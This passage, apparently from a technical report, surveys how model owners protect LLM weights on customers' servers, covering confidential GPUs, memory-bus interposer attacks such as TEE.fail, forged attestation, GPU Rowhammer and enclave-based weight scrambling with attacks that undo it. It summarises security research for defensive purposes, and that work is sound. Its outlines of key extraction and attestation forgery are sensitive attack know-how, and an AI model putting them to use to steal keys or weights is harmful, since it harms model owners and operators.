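*Confidential LLM Inference* describes NVIDIA's protected GPUs as the only accelerators of their kind reaching the market on a large scale in 2025. Gu and colleagues cite research on trusted execution for other AI chips, such as IPUs and NPUs, whose designers had more freedom to change the hardware.

AMD's SEV-TIO is a CPU feature that can admit any device that supports TDISP into a confidential VM. It does not show that AMD's own GPUs can join one. The same is true of Intel's TDX Connect and Intel's accelerators.

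Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, but has chosen NVIDIA's for customers' sites. According to IT-Online, Google offers a preview of its Gemini models on customers' premises, running on Blackwell GPUs in protected mode. The choice suggests that NVIDIA's protected mode was easier for Google to deliver outside its own data centres, though it doesn't prove that TPUs lack one.

A shared standard could widen the choice of accelerators. Linux's code for TDISP is not tied to GPUs or to one manufacturer, and its developers plan to support Arm and RISC-V processors as well as Intel's and AMD's. Any accelerator that has a factory identity key, supports IDE and TDISP, and blocks the host from its memory could connect to a confidential VM in the same way. If accelerators exchange data over a private link, as NVIDIA's do over NVLink, that link would need separate encryption.

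### Links between servers

The largest models run across several servers, whose network cards normally use RDMA to copy data directly between the machines' memories without involving the CPUs. RDMA fails when a network card is outside the trusted area, because the card cannot read private memory or protected GPU memory.

*Confidential LLM Inference* reports that, as a result, all data on H100 machines in the cloud has to pass through the CPU, which slows it considerably, and a protocol such as IPsec has to encrypt it for the network. Asad and Grunseid also expect protection to make transfers between servers harder, but did not measure those transfers.

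TDISP might help, because a confidential VM could admit a network card in the same way as a GPU. The card would then have to prove its identity and firmware, and the model owner would have to trust another manufacturer. IDE would protect the data only as far as the card, so data on the network cable would still need separate encryption.

On a customer's premises, the model owner can usually avoid the problem by specifying a machine whose protected GPUs can hold the entire model. Both Hopper and Blackwell machines can have eight such GPUs, which exchange data in plaintext on Hopper and over encrypted links on Blackwell.

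## Experiments that attack the processors and memory at the ends of the link

An encrypted link protects the weights only if both ends keep its keys secret. At the CPU end, the confidential VM's private memory holds the link keys, the key that decrypts the model file and, during loading, the weights.

This private memory is mostly in ordinary memory modules that plug into the motherboard. The CPU encrypts what it stores there, so someone who taps the connection should learn nothing useful. In 2025, researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that extract secrets despite the encryption. All three place an interposer between a memory module and the CPU.

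### Why memory encryption leaks repeated values

Server processors from Intel and AMD encrypt memory deterministically, so under a given key the same value at the same address always becomes the same ciphertext. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) names this as a major root cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail.

Suppose a protected program uses one memory address to store a number that is 0, 1 or 2. At start-up, it always writes 0, 1 and 2 there in turn as a self-test. Later it writes secret numbers to the same address.

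| Moment | Number written | Ciphertext an observer records |
|---|---|---|
| Self-test | 0 | QX |
| Self-test | 1 | MB |
| Self-test | 2 | RT |
| Later | 1 (secret) | MB |
| Later | 2 (secret) | RT |

The observer knows from the self-test that MB stands for 1 and RT for 2, and can therefore read the secret numbers without learning the encryption key. The same numbers would have different ciphertexts at another address, so the observer would have to start again there.

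Weights are a poor target for this method. The cipher encrypts 16-byte blocks. Each block can hold eight two-byte weights, which have far too many possible combinations to list in advance. Cryptographic keys are a better target. To sign a message, a program repeatedly picks from a short list of values, and the next few bits of the secret key determine each pick, so an observer who recognises the picks can reconstruct the key.

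Intel's earlier version of SGX for consumer processors resisted these attacks because it varied the encryption with every write. Sakurai writes that Intel discontinued it partly for performance reasons. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that the deterministic method was meant to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. A server for large models needs far more than 512 MB, so Intel cannot simply go back to the old design.

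### What the three attacks extracted

Researchers were already attacking the memory bus in 2020, when Lee, Jung and colleagues published *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. They recorded the memory addresses that a protected program used, which SGX left unencrypted, and derived detailed patterns of its memory use, but they did not read the contents. Chuang and colleagues cite a cost of around $170,000 for that kind of equipment.

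The 2025 attacks were much cheaper. The table's cost for WireTap comes from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and its cost for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham. Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025) identifies the Intel processors that the two earlier attacks affect.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
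|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Access needed | Physical, plus control of the host's system software | Physical, plus control of the host's system software | Physical, plus control of the host's system software |
| What the interposer does | Records traffic | Redirects memory accesses | Records traffic |
| Stated equipment cost | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Processors | Third-generation Intel Xeon | Third-generation Intel Xeon; KU Leuven also names AMD's SEV | Fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 in the tests |
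| Result | SGX attestation key | Read and write access to SGX memory | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from a confidential VM on AMD |

These prices do not include the attackers' skill and time, but Chuang and colleagues say that hobbyists could carry out their attack with second-hand equipment. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes, presumably not counting preparation. According to the report, the attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel. This would be a second obstacle in a cloud data centre, but a customer who owns the server already controls the host's operating system.

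The cost is also small compared with the value of a model. Zhu and colleagues gave $1 million as an example of an annual licence fee, so even $170,000 of equipment would have paid for itself within a year.

TEE.fail matters most to model owners because it works on current servers. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* quotes the researchers as saying that the DDR5 machines include the latest versions of TDX and SEV-SNP, and that NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing relies on confidential VMs of this kind. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the newer Xeon 6 among the platforms the work covers.

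On Intel machines, one Intel-signed enclave holds the secret key that certifies the keys used to sign all SGX and TDX reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from a machine that Intel's attestation rated "UpToDate", so a model owner could not have excluded the machine by requiring the latest security updates. Anyone who has the key can certify their own signing keys and use them to sign any SGX or TDX report.

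AMD's Zen 5 processors have a feature that hides a VM's encrypted memory from the hypervisor so that software cannot recognise repeated ciphertexts, but an interposer on the memory bus can still see them. Chuang and colleagues used an interposer to extract signing keys from OpenSSL running in a confidential VM. These keys are less useful for forging attestation than Intel's, but the result shows that secrets inside an AMD confidential VM are also at risk.

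Making the attestation key safer would solve only part of the problem, because an attacker may not need a forged report. In another test, Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key directly from an enclave of Secret, a blockchain system, and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network. A TEE that receives a model's decryption key from the owner also uses a private key to unlock it. Whether the same method would extract that private key depends on the encryption software in the VM.

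### How an unprotected machine passes attestation

Normally the model owner checks two reports, one from the CPU about the confidential VM and one from the GPU about its firmware and settings. The GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU is in protected mode somewhere, but does not identify the VM that uses it.

Chuang and colleagues combined a forged TDX report with an NVIDIA report from a different computer and presented both as their own. They tested the attack on *dstack*, software from Phala Network for running applications in TDX. Two applications, one for hosting programming notebooks and one for using a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without TEE protection.

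In those tests, the forgery deceived users who entrusted their data to an operator. It would deceive a model owner's key service in the same way:

| What the key service checks | What it concludes | What is true after the forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the CPU's report | A confidential VM sent the report | Ordinary software sent it, using an extracted key |
| Fingerprint of the software | The approved serving program is running | The thief copied the expected fingerprint |
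| GPU's report | The VM uses a protected GPU | The protected GPU is in another computer |
| Public key in the CPU's report | Only the TEE can decrypt the reply | The thief has the matching private key |

The service then encrypts the model's decryption key for the thief. A customer who steals the model this way already has the encrypted file, and can use the key to copy every weight without tapping the PCIe link or breaking the GPU's firewall or any of its 44 session keys.

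A stricter list of approved software would not help against forged reports. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a form for documenting a protected server, requires the VM software's fingerprint to be registered before production keys are released. This requirement stops a customer from running altered software in a genuine VM, but a forged report can contain the registered fingerprint.

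The thief can also extract the attestation key from one machine and use it to forge reports elsewhere. The customer could buy a cheap server with a suitable CPU and take as long as needed to attack it, without touching the model owner's server. The forged reports would work until Intel or the model owner stopped accepting that machine's certificate, and neither would have an obvious reason to do so before the theft was discovered.

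### Whether the makers have tied the two reports together

As of October 2026, none of NVIDIA, Intel and AMD appears to have announced a change that ties a GPU's report to a particular VM. Intel's documentation for Trust Authority, its attestation service, describes a combined check of a TDX VM and an NVIDIA GPU, but the evidence for the two is independent. The service verifies the CPU's report itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. Intel says the server containing the GPU can be local or remote. A positive result shows that both reports are valid, but not that they come from the same machine.

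Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, the three companies most involved in such checks, are working on a common format for the results. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard with contributors from all three, covers TDX VMs with protected NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. A common format makes the results easier to use, but does not itself tie the CPU to the GPU in hardware.

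The PCIe standard's TDISP protocol would connect the two more closely, but NVIDIA's drivers still used a staging buffer in the latest published tests. Even with TDISP, the model owner would learn about the connection from a VM whose identity depends on the CPU's report, so an attacker who extracted a CPU key could undermine that evidence too.

Tying the reports together would help less against a customer than against other thieves, because a customer who has bought a GPU server does not need to borrow a GPU report. The GPU does not check whether it is serving a genuine confidential VM, so the customer's own software could open a session with it and obtain a report tied to that session. With an extracted CPU key, the customer could then pass this software off as a confidential VM.

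To remove this weakness, the model owner would have to avoid relying on the CPU. The owner could, for example, send the decryption key directly to the GPU and have the GPU decrypt the model file. In NVIDIA's present design, the confidential VM decrypts the file first, so a successful attack on the CPU's attestation exposes the model even if the GPU works as intended.

### The makers' reply

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results, but reply that their products were never meant to stop attacks of this kind. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel likewise says that TEE.fail does not change its position on physical attacks.

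Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by pointing to its 2021 paper, which had already described the limits of its memory encryption. Against an attacker with physical access, the encryption offers limited secrecy and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel therefore decided not to issue a CVE, an identifier the industry uses to track security flaws. A model owner who searches for known flaws by CVE could miss these attacks.

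A software update cannot fix the problem. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, microcode (the updatable instructions inside a processor) cannot change the encryption used by existing CPUs. They expect bus attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

Intel does offer an optional mode that also checks the integrity of memory, available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. Intel recommends it as added protection against attacks such as Battering RAM. In this mode, the CPU stores a short check value with each line of memory and verifies it when reading the line back (Intel, 2026). The mode uses space that would otherwise hold error-correcting codes, which makes the memory somewhat less reliable.

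This helps against an interposer that redirects memory accesses, because the check value depends on the address. The integrity check cannot detect an interposer that only listens, because listening changes no data. The encryption is still AES-XTS, the deterministic method that Chuang and colleagues exploited.

In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur promised that NVIDIA's system withstands interposers on main memory. Only the CPU can provide that protection, but two months later Intel and AMD confirmed that they exclude such attacks from what their CPUs protect against. A model owner should rely only on the narrower protection that Intel and AMD promise.

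Schneier objects to the exclusion altogether because, in his view, secure enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access. A TEE that stops only remote intruders and dishonest administrators without physical access is still useful in a cloud data centre, where it rules out many possible thieves. But model owners who install their models on customers' premises need protection against physical access.

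### Guarded data centres and the customer's own building

Intel and AMD leave physical security to whoever houses the machine. Cloud companies can argue that guards, locks and access rules keep interposers away from their servers. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that users therefore have to trust the physical location of a confidential VM. It adds that attestation proves the processor is genuine but gives no details of its surroundings.

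This is a reasonable defence for a large cloud company, which has little use for one tenant's model. On a customer's premises, however, the guards work for the customer. They may keep burglars out, but the customer can order them to let its own engineers in. Better locks would protect the customer's data but do little to protect the model from the customer.

The model owner could place the server in a building guarded by a third party. The customer might accept this if it mainly wants to avoid a public cloud, but it would lose physical control of the server, which is one of the main features of an on-premises installation.

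### Having an organisation vouch for the machine

Sakurai's TEE Anchor is meant to supply the missing information about a machine's surroundings. Every processor that supports one of the major TEEs has a unique number, the chip ID. An organisation reads the chip ID from each machine it manages and signs a certificate containing it. The model owner carries out ordinary attestation, then checks that the chip ID in the attestation evidence matches the one in the certificate.

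The match rules out machines that the organisation does not manage. An attacker can extract an attestation key from a server at home and use it to sign false reports. But the CPU maker's certificate ties the key to that server's chip ID, so the attacker cannot pass the server off as one in a bank's data centre, for example. If the organisation sells a machine or suspects an attack, it can withdraw its own certificate without waiting for the CPU maker.

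Sakurai built a prototype for TEEs from Intel, AMD and Arm. The additional check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel TDX, which is negligible for a server that checks attestation before loading a model. For Arm, Sakurai used an emulator because no production hardware was available.

The design assumes the attacker has no physical access to the organisation's machines and makes the organisation responsible for keeping them safe. If the customer signs the certificates, they tell the model owner only that the server belongs to the customer, which the model owner already knew. The customer can then attack that server and use the server's key to sign false reports with an approved chip ID.

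TEE Anchor is more useful if the model owner is the organisation that vouches for the servers. The owner could record each server's chip ID before delivery and release keys only to those servers. Outsiders with a key extracted from another machine would get nothing. The customer would also have to attack the delivered server, since a key extracted from a cheap practice machine would be tied to the wrong chip ID. This makes tampering somewhat easier to notice, for example through broken seals at an inspection, but does not prevent it.

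Sakurai compares the design with several others, which run into the same difficulty on a customer-owned server:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Difficulty when the customer owns it |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | Its owner | The customer is the owner |
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud company registered with AMD | Most customers are not cloud companies |
| Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) | The data centre operator, through a TPM | The customer operates the machine and can attack its TPM |
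| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations | They may confirm the location, but the location is the customer's building |

*Mind the Gap*, by the developers of DCEA, argues for combining a source of trust from the chip maker with one from the data centre operator. This works when the operator is independent of the attacker. Chuang and colleagues similarly recommend accepting only CPUs in places known to be secure. That advice gives a model owner a reason to refuse some installations, because a server in the customer's own building does not meet the condition.

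### Attacks on GPU memory

Two studies from 2026 attack the GPU instead of the CPU's memory. Neither needs an interposer, but both require the attacker to run a program on the same GPU as the victim.

In *GPUBreach* (2026), Lin, Yan and colleagues used Rowhammer to change bits in a GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program may use. Rowhammer is a weakness of memory chips in which rapid, repeated access to one row of cells changes bits in a neighbouring row. The changed page tables gave an ordinary program access to the whole GPU memory, including other programs' data. The program could read a language model's weights, steal cryptographic keys and alter the code of another model so that its accuracy fell from as much as 80% to zero. It could also take over the host through the GPU driver.

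Lin and colleagues demonstrated the attack on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, with error correction (ECC) switched off. Two cloud providers they examined left ECC off by default, since it reduces memory capacity by about 6% and can slow these cards by up to 10%. The attack does not work with ECC on, but Lin and colleagues warn that researchers have defeated error correction in CPU memory by changing more bits at once.

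When Lin and colleagues wrote their paper, no one had demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on HBM, the memory that data-centre GPUs use. NVIDIA says in its security notice that Rowhammer may affect several GPU generations, including Hopper and Blackwell. Lin and colleagues list the effect of their attack in confidential computing mode as unknown, so the model owner cannot assume that this mode stops it.

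A customer with an ordinary GPU does not need GPUBreach, because an administrator can already read the GPU's memory through its address windows. On a protected GPU, the attack would matter if the customer could run programs alongside the model, perhaps to adapt it or to process their own data. If the model owner approves all the software in the VM and no one else can use the GPU, the customer cannot launch the attack.

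To meet that condition, the serving program must not accept plug-ins or model files that contain the customer's code. The customer could also exploit a flaw that lets a specially prepared request run code. The model owner should therefore keep ECC on as well, particularly on protected cards without HBM.

Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, studied leaks between users who share a GH200, a module that combines an NVIDIA CPU with a Hopper GPU. Operators can divide the GPU into partitions that should be isolated from each other, but the partitions share counters that track memory use and a driver that handles memory transfers for all of them. A program in one partition can therefore observe delays that depend on activity in another.

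The researchers could tell from these delays which of several language models was running, with around 90% accuracy or more. They also estimated the length of a user's prompt to within 4.6 tokens (words or parts of words) on average. They did not recover any weights. NVIDIA replied that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leaks are coarse and untrusted users do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answer that the attack does not require untrusted users to share NVLink.

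For a model owner, the more relevant result is that two cooperating programs in different partitions could exchange about 8,500 bits per second. At that rate, leaking 140 GB of weights would take more than four years, but leaking a 256-bit decryption key would take a fraction of a second. The sending program would need access to the key, so it would have to run inside the protected VM. Checking the VM's software rules out such a program if the attestation report is genuine.

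## Experiments that split or scramble a model for GPUs without confidential computing

A model owner can also try to protect a model on a GPU without confidential computing by keeping a small secret part of the model in a CPU enclave. The GPU still does most of the arithmetic, but a customer who tapped the PCIe link or read the GPU's memory would copy weights that are useless without the secret part.

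Most researchers in this area design for phones, cars and workstations, where protected GPUs are rare or too expensive. In *TEESlice*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report that an H100 cost about $30,000 in June 2024, while an RTX 4090, a consumer card without confidential computing, cost less than $2,000. They add that keeping the whole model in the enclave could make the model 50 times slower.

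Researchers use the black-box attack as a baseline, in which a thief has only the model's answers to train a copy on. A defence succeeds if full access to the GPU gives a thief no advantage over this baseline. The designs below all assume that the enclave is secure.

### TEESlice and the earlier splits

In the first designs, researchers trained a model in the usual way and then chose a part to hide. Li and colleagues reviewed papers from 2018 to 2023 and found five choices: the first layers, the middle layers, the last layers, the largest weights, and the non-linear operations between layers. The papers' own tests suggested that the exposed part was of little use to a thief.

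Those tests did not account for attacks that use public models. Companies often build a private model by fine-tuning a public one (training it further on their own data), and a thief can download the same public model to help fill in the hidden parts. When Li and colleagues tested this attack against one design of each type, the stolen copies had 3.85 to 4.56 times the accuracy of a black-box thief's copy, compared with 4.57 times when the model was completely unprotected.

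Li and colleagues blame the order of work. Training on private data can change weights throughout the model, so no small part contains everything private. TEESlice splits the model before training it:

1. The model owner takes a public model as the backbone.
2. The owner adds small private slices and trains them on the private data. The slices start large, and a pruning procedure then shrinks them as far as it can without losing much accuracy.
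3. On the customer's machine, the GPU runs the backbone and the enclave runs the slices.

The GPU therefore holds only weights that anyone can download. Li and colleagues tested TEESlice on image classifiers and on language models adapted with LoRA. A thief with access to the GPU did no better than one who could only query the model, and the protected classifiers were as accurate as the originals. They reported that TEESlice needed a tenth of the computation of other ways of splitting the model.

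This approach suits a company that sells an adapted version of a public model. A company that trained its model from scratch has no public backbone, so every weight would have to go into a slice. It could build a new model on a public backbone, but that would be a different product.

### How a mask hides the input but not the weights

A company whose model is entirely private has to disguise the weights it gives the GPU. The enclave must also disguise the values it exchanges with the GPU, because a layer's inputs and outputs can reveal its weights.

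The enclave usually hides these values with a mask, a random vector that it adds to the input and whose effect it later subtracts from the output. For example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs might have the input x = (5, 6) and a weight matrix W with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), so the correct output xW is (23, 34). The enclave has chosen the mask r = (10, 20) in advance and stored the product rW = (70, 100).

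| Where | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave | x + r | (15, 26) |
| GPU | (x + r)W | (93, 134) |
| Enclave | (x + r)W − rW | (23, 34) |

The method works because (x + r)W equals xW + rW. It fails for non-linear operations, so the enclave usually carries those out itself.

The thief sees (15, 26) but can't tell how much of each number is input. Real systems convert all values to whole numbers and calculate modulo a large prime, so a fresh random mask makes every input equally likely. This is a one-time pad, which nobody can break as long as each mask is random and the enclave uses it only once.

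But the mask hides only x. The GPU also needs W for the multiplication, and in this example it has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) in plaintext, so the weights must be disguised separately.

### TransLinkGuard's permuted weights

*TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024), from a different team than TEESlice, disguises the weights by permuting them (changing their order). If the model owner swaps the two rows in the example, W becomes (3, 4) and (1, 2), and the input (5, 6) gives the wrong result, (21, 32). The enclave stores the new row order and supplies the input as (6, 5), which gives the correct (23, 34).

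A thief needs only one guess to restore the order of two scrambled rows. But each layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, has a matrix with 14,336 rows, and nobody could try all their possible orders.

TransLinkGuard applies this to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models:

1. Before delivery, the model owner permutes each layer in its own secret order. Only the enclave receives the orders.
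2. The GPU runs the first half of a layer. Its input arrives in the matching order, so the permutation cancels out.
3. In the second half, the GPU multiplies by one matrix, and the enclave masks the result and puts it in the secret order for the next matrix.
4. The GPU multiplies the masked values by that matrix.
5. The enclave subtracts the mask's effect and puts the result in the order that the following layer expects.

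With TransLinkGuard, a copied model produces nonsense without the enclave, which has to take part in every request. The paper reports that copying the model gave a thief almost no advantage over black-box access, that accuracy did not change, and that the overhead was negligible. Two later teams rebuilt the scheme and found weaknesses, and one measured a large slowdown.

### Matching scrambled weights to a public model

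*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) treats each column of a weight matrix as an arrow. Permuting the columns reorders the arrows, and scaling a column changes its arrow's length, but neither changes any arrow's direction.

Fine-tuning hardly changes a column's direction either. Wang and colleagues measured this by cosine distance, which is 0 for columns that point the same way and 1 for columns at right angles. On average, a fine-tuned column was 0.0006 from its public original and 0.80 from the next most similar column. Their attack, ArrowMatch, pairs each scrambled column with the public column closest to it in direction. It returned at least 99.98% of columns to their correct positions. The thief then corrects the columns' lengths by training briefly on less than 1% of the original training data.

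The first four columns of results below show the accuracy of the thief's copy when TransLinkGuard protects the model, when nothing protects it, and in a black-box attack. The last column is for ArrowCloak, the defence Wang and colleagues propose.

| Model and task | Scrambled weights without matching | With ArrowMatch | No protection | Black-box | ArrowMatch against ArrowCloak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
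| ViT-Base, images (CIFAR-10) | 16.87% | 98.56% | 98.84% | 51.92% | 68.53% |
| BERT-Base, text (SST-2) | 50.92% | 91.74% | 91.86% | 55.28% | 73.51% |
| GPT2-Base, text (MNLI) | 33.96% | 81.15% | 81.15% | 42.64% | 48.85% |
| GPT2-XL, text (SST-2) | 50.92% | 94.95% | 94.95% | 66.97% | 60.21% |

The tasks have ten, two, three and two possible answers, so a thief who uses the scrambled weights directly does little better than guessing. TransLinkGuard got good results because its tests assumed a thief who started from the exposed weights and trained on a small dataset. ArrowMatch removes almost all of the protection, and it worked nearly as well against four other schemes (SOTER, TSQP, Tempo and ShadowNet).

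ArrowCloak adds a different multiple of a secret vector to each column of a weight matrix, which changes the columns' directions. The enclave can correct the result with little computation because it only has to multiply the input by that one vector. Across all tests, the attacker reached 1.10 times the black-box accuracy on average, though the table shows a much larger gain on two of the tasks.

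On a desktop machine with SGX, GPT2-XL took 23.3 seconds to process one input when the whole model ran in the enclave and 6.4 seconds with ArrowCloak. Across the tests, GPU arithmetic took about 16% of ArrowCloak's time, and the enclave's work and data transfers took the rest.

Wang and colleagues also argue that undoing ArrowCloak amounts to solving Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. But their derivation, which writes the thief's problem as an LWE problem, shows only that someone who could solve LWE could break ArrowCloak. A security proof has to show the reverse, that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. ArrowCloak may well be hard to break, but the evidence for this is that ArrowMatch, an attack that ArrowCloak's designers built for older schemes, failed against it.

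All the models in these tests were fine-tuned from public ones, and the largest had 1.5 billion weights. Wang and colleagues accept that simpler schemes may protect a model trained from scratch, since the thief then has no public weights for comparison. The companies with the most valuable models are in this position, but their weights are still at risk if the enclave reuses its masks.

### Masks from a fixed set

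The enclave can use a mask only if it has the product rW, and computing rW is the same multiplication that the GPU was supposed to do. Preparing the products in advance takes a lot of storage. For Llama 3 8B, each token needs a mask of 14,336 numbers and a product of 4,096 numbers in each of 32 layers. At four bytes per number, that is about 2.4 MB per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would use up about 2.4 GB of masks and products.

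*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) examines a shortcut in which the enclave stores about ten masks with their products and mixes the masks in new random proportions each time. The enclave can mix the products in the same proportions, which takes little computation.

The random-looking mixtures all have the same ingredients. In the two-number example, suppose every mask is a multiple of (10, 20). The second number of the mask is then always twice the first, so doubling the first masked value and subtracting the second cancels the mask. For the masked input (15, 26) this gives 4, as it does for the true input (5, 6). Masking the input with any other multiple of (10, 20) would give the same result, so the thief learns something about the input every time.

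With 14,336 numbers, ten stored masks leave nearly all such combinations unchanged. A thief who has collected slightly more than ten masks can identify these combinations and use them to recover the secret order of the weights. Saini and colleagues simulated this attack on a system built like TransLinkGuard. For Llama 3 8B, it took 14,346 queries and about 6.2 minutes per layer, or a little over three hours for the whole model. A layer of Llama 3.1 405B took about 101 minutes. The attack doesn't require a related public model.

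| Llama 3 8B | Correct answers on GSM8K, a set of maths problems | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 82.34% | 240 |
| Protected, with reused masks | 82.34% | 18 |
| The thief's copy | 82.34% | 240 |

The protected model ran 13 times slower than the unprotected one, so the paying customer's model would be much slower than the thief's. Saini and colleagues' enclave program used a single processor thread. A better program would narrow the gap, but the overhead is unlikely to be negligible for a model this size.

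Storing more masks or mixing a random selection of them only delayed the attack, so the fast version of the scheme is not secure. Fresh masks would stop the attack, but they raised the wait for the first token from 3.6 seconds to 187 seconds, which few customers would accept.

The attack also requires the thief to send the enclave invented values in place of the GPU's results. An enclave that checked the GPU's work might reject them, but Saini and colleagues also defeated the checks in SOTER and TSQP. Those checks hide test inputs, each mixed from a fixed set of ten, among the real inputs.

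Other recent designs also save memory by reuse. *LoRO* (2025) generates the masks for all layers from a few shared factors. The paper reports that a thief reaches 0.94 times the black-box accuracy, and that latency is 1.49 times the baseline, compared with 112 times when the whole model runs in the enclave. Sharing factors might leave a pattern of the kind Saini and colleagues exploited, so a model owner should want to see the same attack tried on *LoRO*.

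### MirageNet's shared filters and decoys

Zheng, Li and Ding (2026), in *MirageNet*, protect image-recognition networks, whose layers consist of filters, small grids of weights that the GPU applies across the image. Their method works as follows:

1. For each layer, the model owner generates a few random filters and subtracts a secret mixture of them from every true filter.
2. The owner adds the random filters and some decoys to the layer and shuffles everything.
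3. The GPU applies all the filters to a masked input.
4. The enclave ignores the decoys, adds the missing mixture back, removes the mask and restores the order.

Zheng and colleagues tested AlexNet, two sizes of ResNet and VGG16 on three sets of small images and found no change in accuracy. AlexNet processed images at 0.72 times the speed of a baseline that already combined an enclave with a GPU, so the slowdown against an ordinary GPU is probably larger. They leave the attention blocks of transformers to future work, so the method doesn't yet cover language models.

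The thief reached only 0.56 times the black-box accuracy, compared with 2.6 times for an unprotected model. A thief can always ignore the scrambled weights and carry out a black-box attack instead, so a result below 1 shows only that the weights misled this particular attack. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in five older schemes, where a simple attack reached an average of 0.64 times the black-box accuracy and ArrowMatch then broke all five.

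The published algorithm also has a weakness. It subtracts the same mixture from every filter in a layer, so the difference between two scrambled filters equals the difference between the true ones, apart from the shuffling. Zheng and colleagues tested the scheme against a thief who looks for similarities with public models, but they do not report an attack that uses these differences. Their abstract gives a 16% reduction in overhead, followed by a note to replace the figure with the real value. The results are best treated as preliminary.

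### Weights that leak through an enclave's memory accesses

The designs also assume that the enclave reveals nothing about its work, which SGX does not guarantee. The operating system manages the enclave's encrypted memory in blocks called pages, so an administrator can observe which page the enclave uses at each step.

In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) used patterns of page accesses to recover a network's weights. An activation function is the non-linear operation at the end of a layer. Common versions calculate an exponential, and the standard code for exponentials takes different routes for small, medium and large inputs, each with a different pattern of page accesses. By varying the network's input, an attacker can find the point where the route changes, and that point depends on the weights.

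Spielman and colleagues recovered every first-layer weight of a small network with 11 inputs, with an average error below 1%. This took about 20 queries per weight after an initial calibration. The attack needs administrator rights, which customers have on their own hardware, but not physical access.

At 20 queries per weight, nobody could copy a language model with billions of weights this way, and Spielman and colleagues only partly recovered deeper layers. But the split designs put this kind of operation in the enclave, and TEESlice's private slices are small by design.

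TransLinkGuard's enclave holds a secret order instead of weights, and rearranging numbers in that order also produces memory accesses that depend on a secret. At four bytes each, the 14,336 numbers in a Llama 3 8B layer fill 14 memory pages, so a carelessly written program might reveal which page each number came from. Spielman and colleagues did not test this case.

Programmers can avoid such leaks by writing code that accesses memory the same way for every input, as good encryption libraries do. Intel leaves this to the developer. Spielman and colleagues found that the popular machine-learning libraries they surveyed widely use activation functions whose memory accesses depend on the input. A model owner who builds a split design therefore can't simply reuse standard code.

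### What CloakLM adds to confidential computing

Jain and colleagues also propose CloakLM as a defense against bus snooping. It scatters the 2 MB pages of GPU memory that serving software normally fills in order, and can reshuffle them while the model is running. This doesn't affect the software because the page table, which the GPU uses to find each page, changes too.

Jain and colleagues tested language models with 8 to 30 billion weights. The shuffling took 1.6 to 3 seconds, and they measured no slowdown in operation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of the model in neighbouring pages fell from 91% to 2%.

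The researchers tried to rebuild models from a raw copy of GPU memory by testing different orders of the pieces until one gave a known correct answer. On an ordinary server, they recovered up to 11 GB of a model in about eight hours. With CloakLM, the same method failed to recover even 64 MB (32 pages) in the same time.

Testing orders blindly is a weak attack, however, because each page still contains about a million plaintext weights in their original sequence. If the model comes from a public one, a thief could compare the pages with the public weights, much as ArrowMatch compares columns. Jain and colleagues want reconstruction to cost more than training an equivalent model, but an eight-hour test of one method can't establish that it does.

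CloakLM is designed to protect against outsiders who obtain raw data without controlling the server, such as other tenants in a shared data centre or someone with a probe. A customer who administers an ordinary server could defeat it by reading the page table or changing the serving software.

Inside a confidential VM, CloakLM could add a second obstacle. A thief who got past the GPU's firewall through a firmware flaw, or who probed the chips, would find the pages out of order. The benefit may be small if the thief copies the entire memory. A GPU keeps its page tables in that same memory, which is why Lin and colleagues' Rowhammer attack worked, so the copy would probably include the information needed to reorder the pages.

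### Guarantees and higher costs for the thief

A random mask that the enclave uses only once mathematically guarantees secrecy, but only for the values that pass between the enclave and the GPU. TEESlice comes closest to a guarantee for weights, since the private weights never leave the enclave. It protects additions to a public model, and it still depends on the enclave hiding the slices' inputs and outputs.

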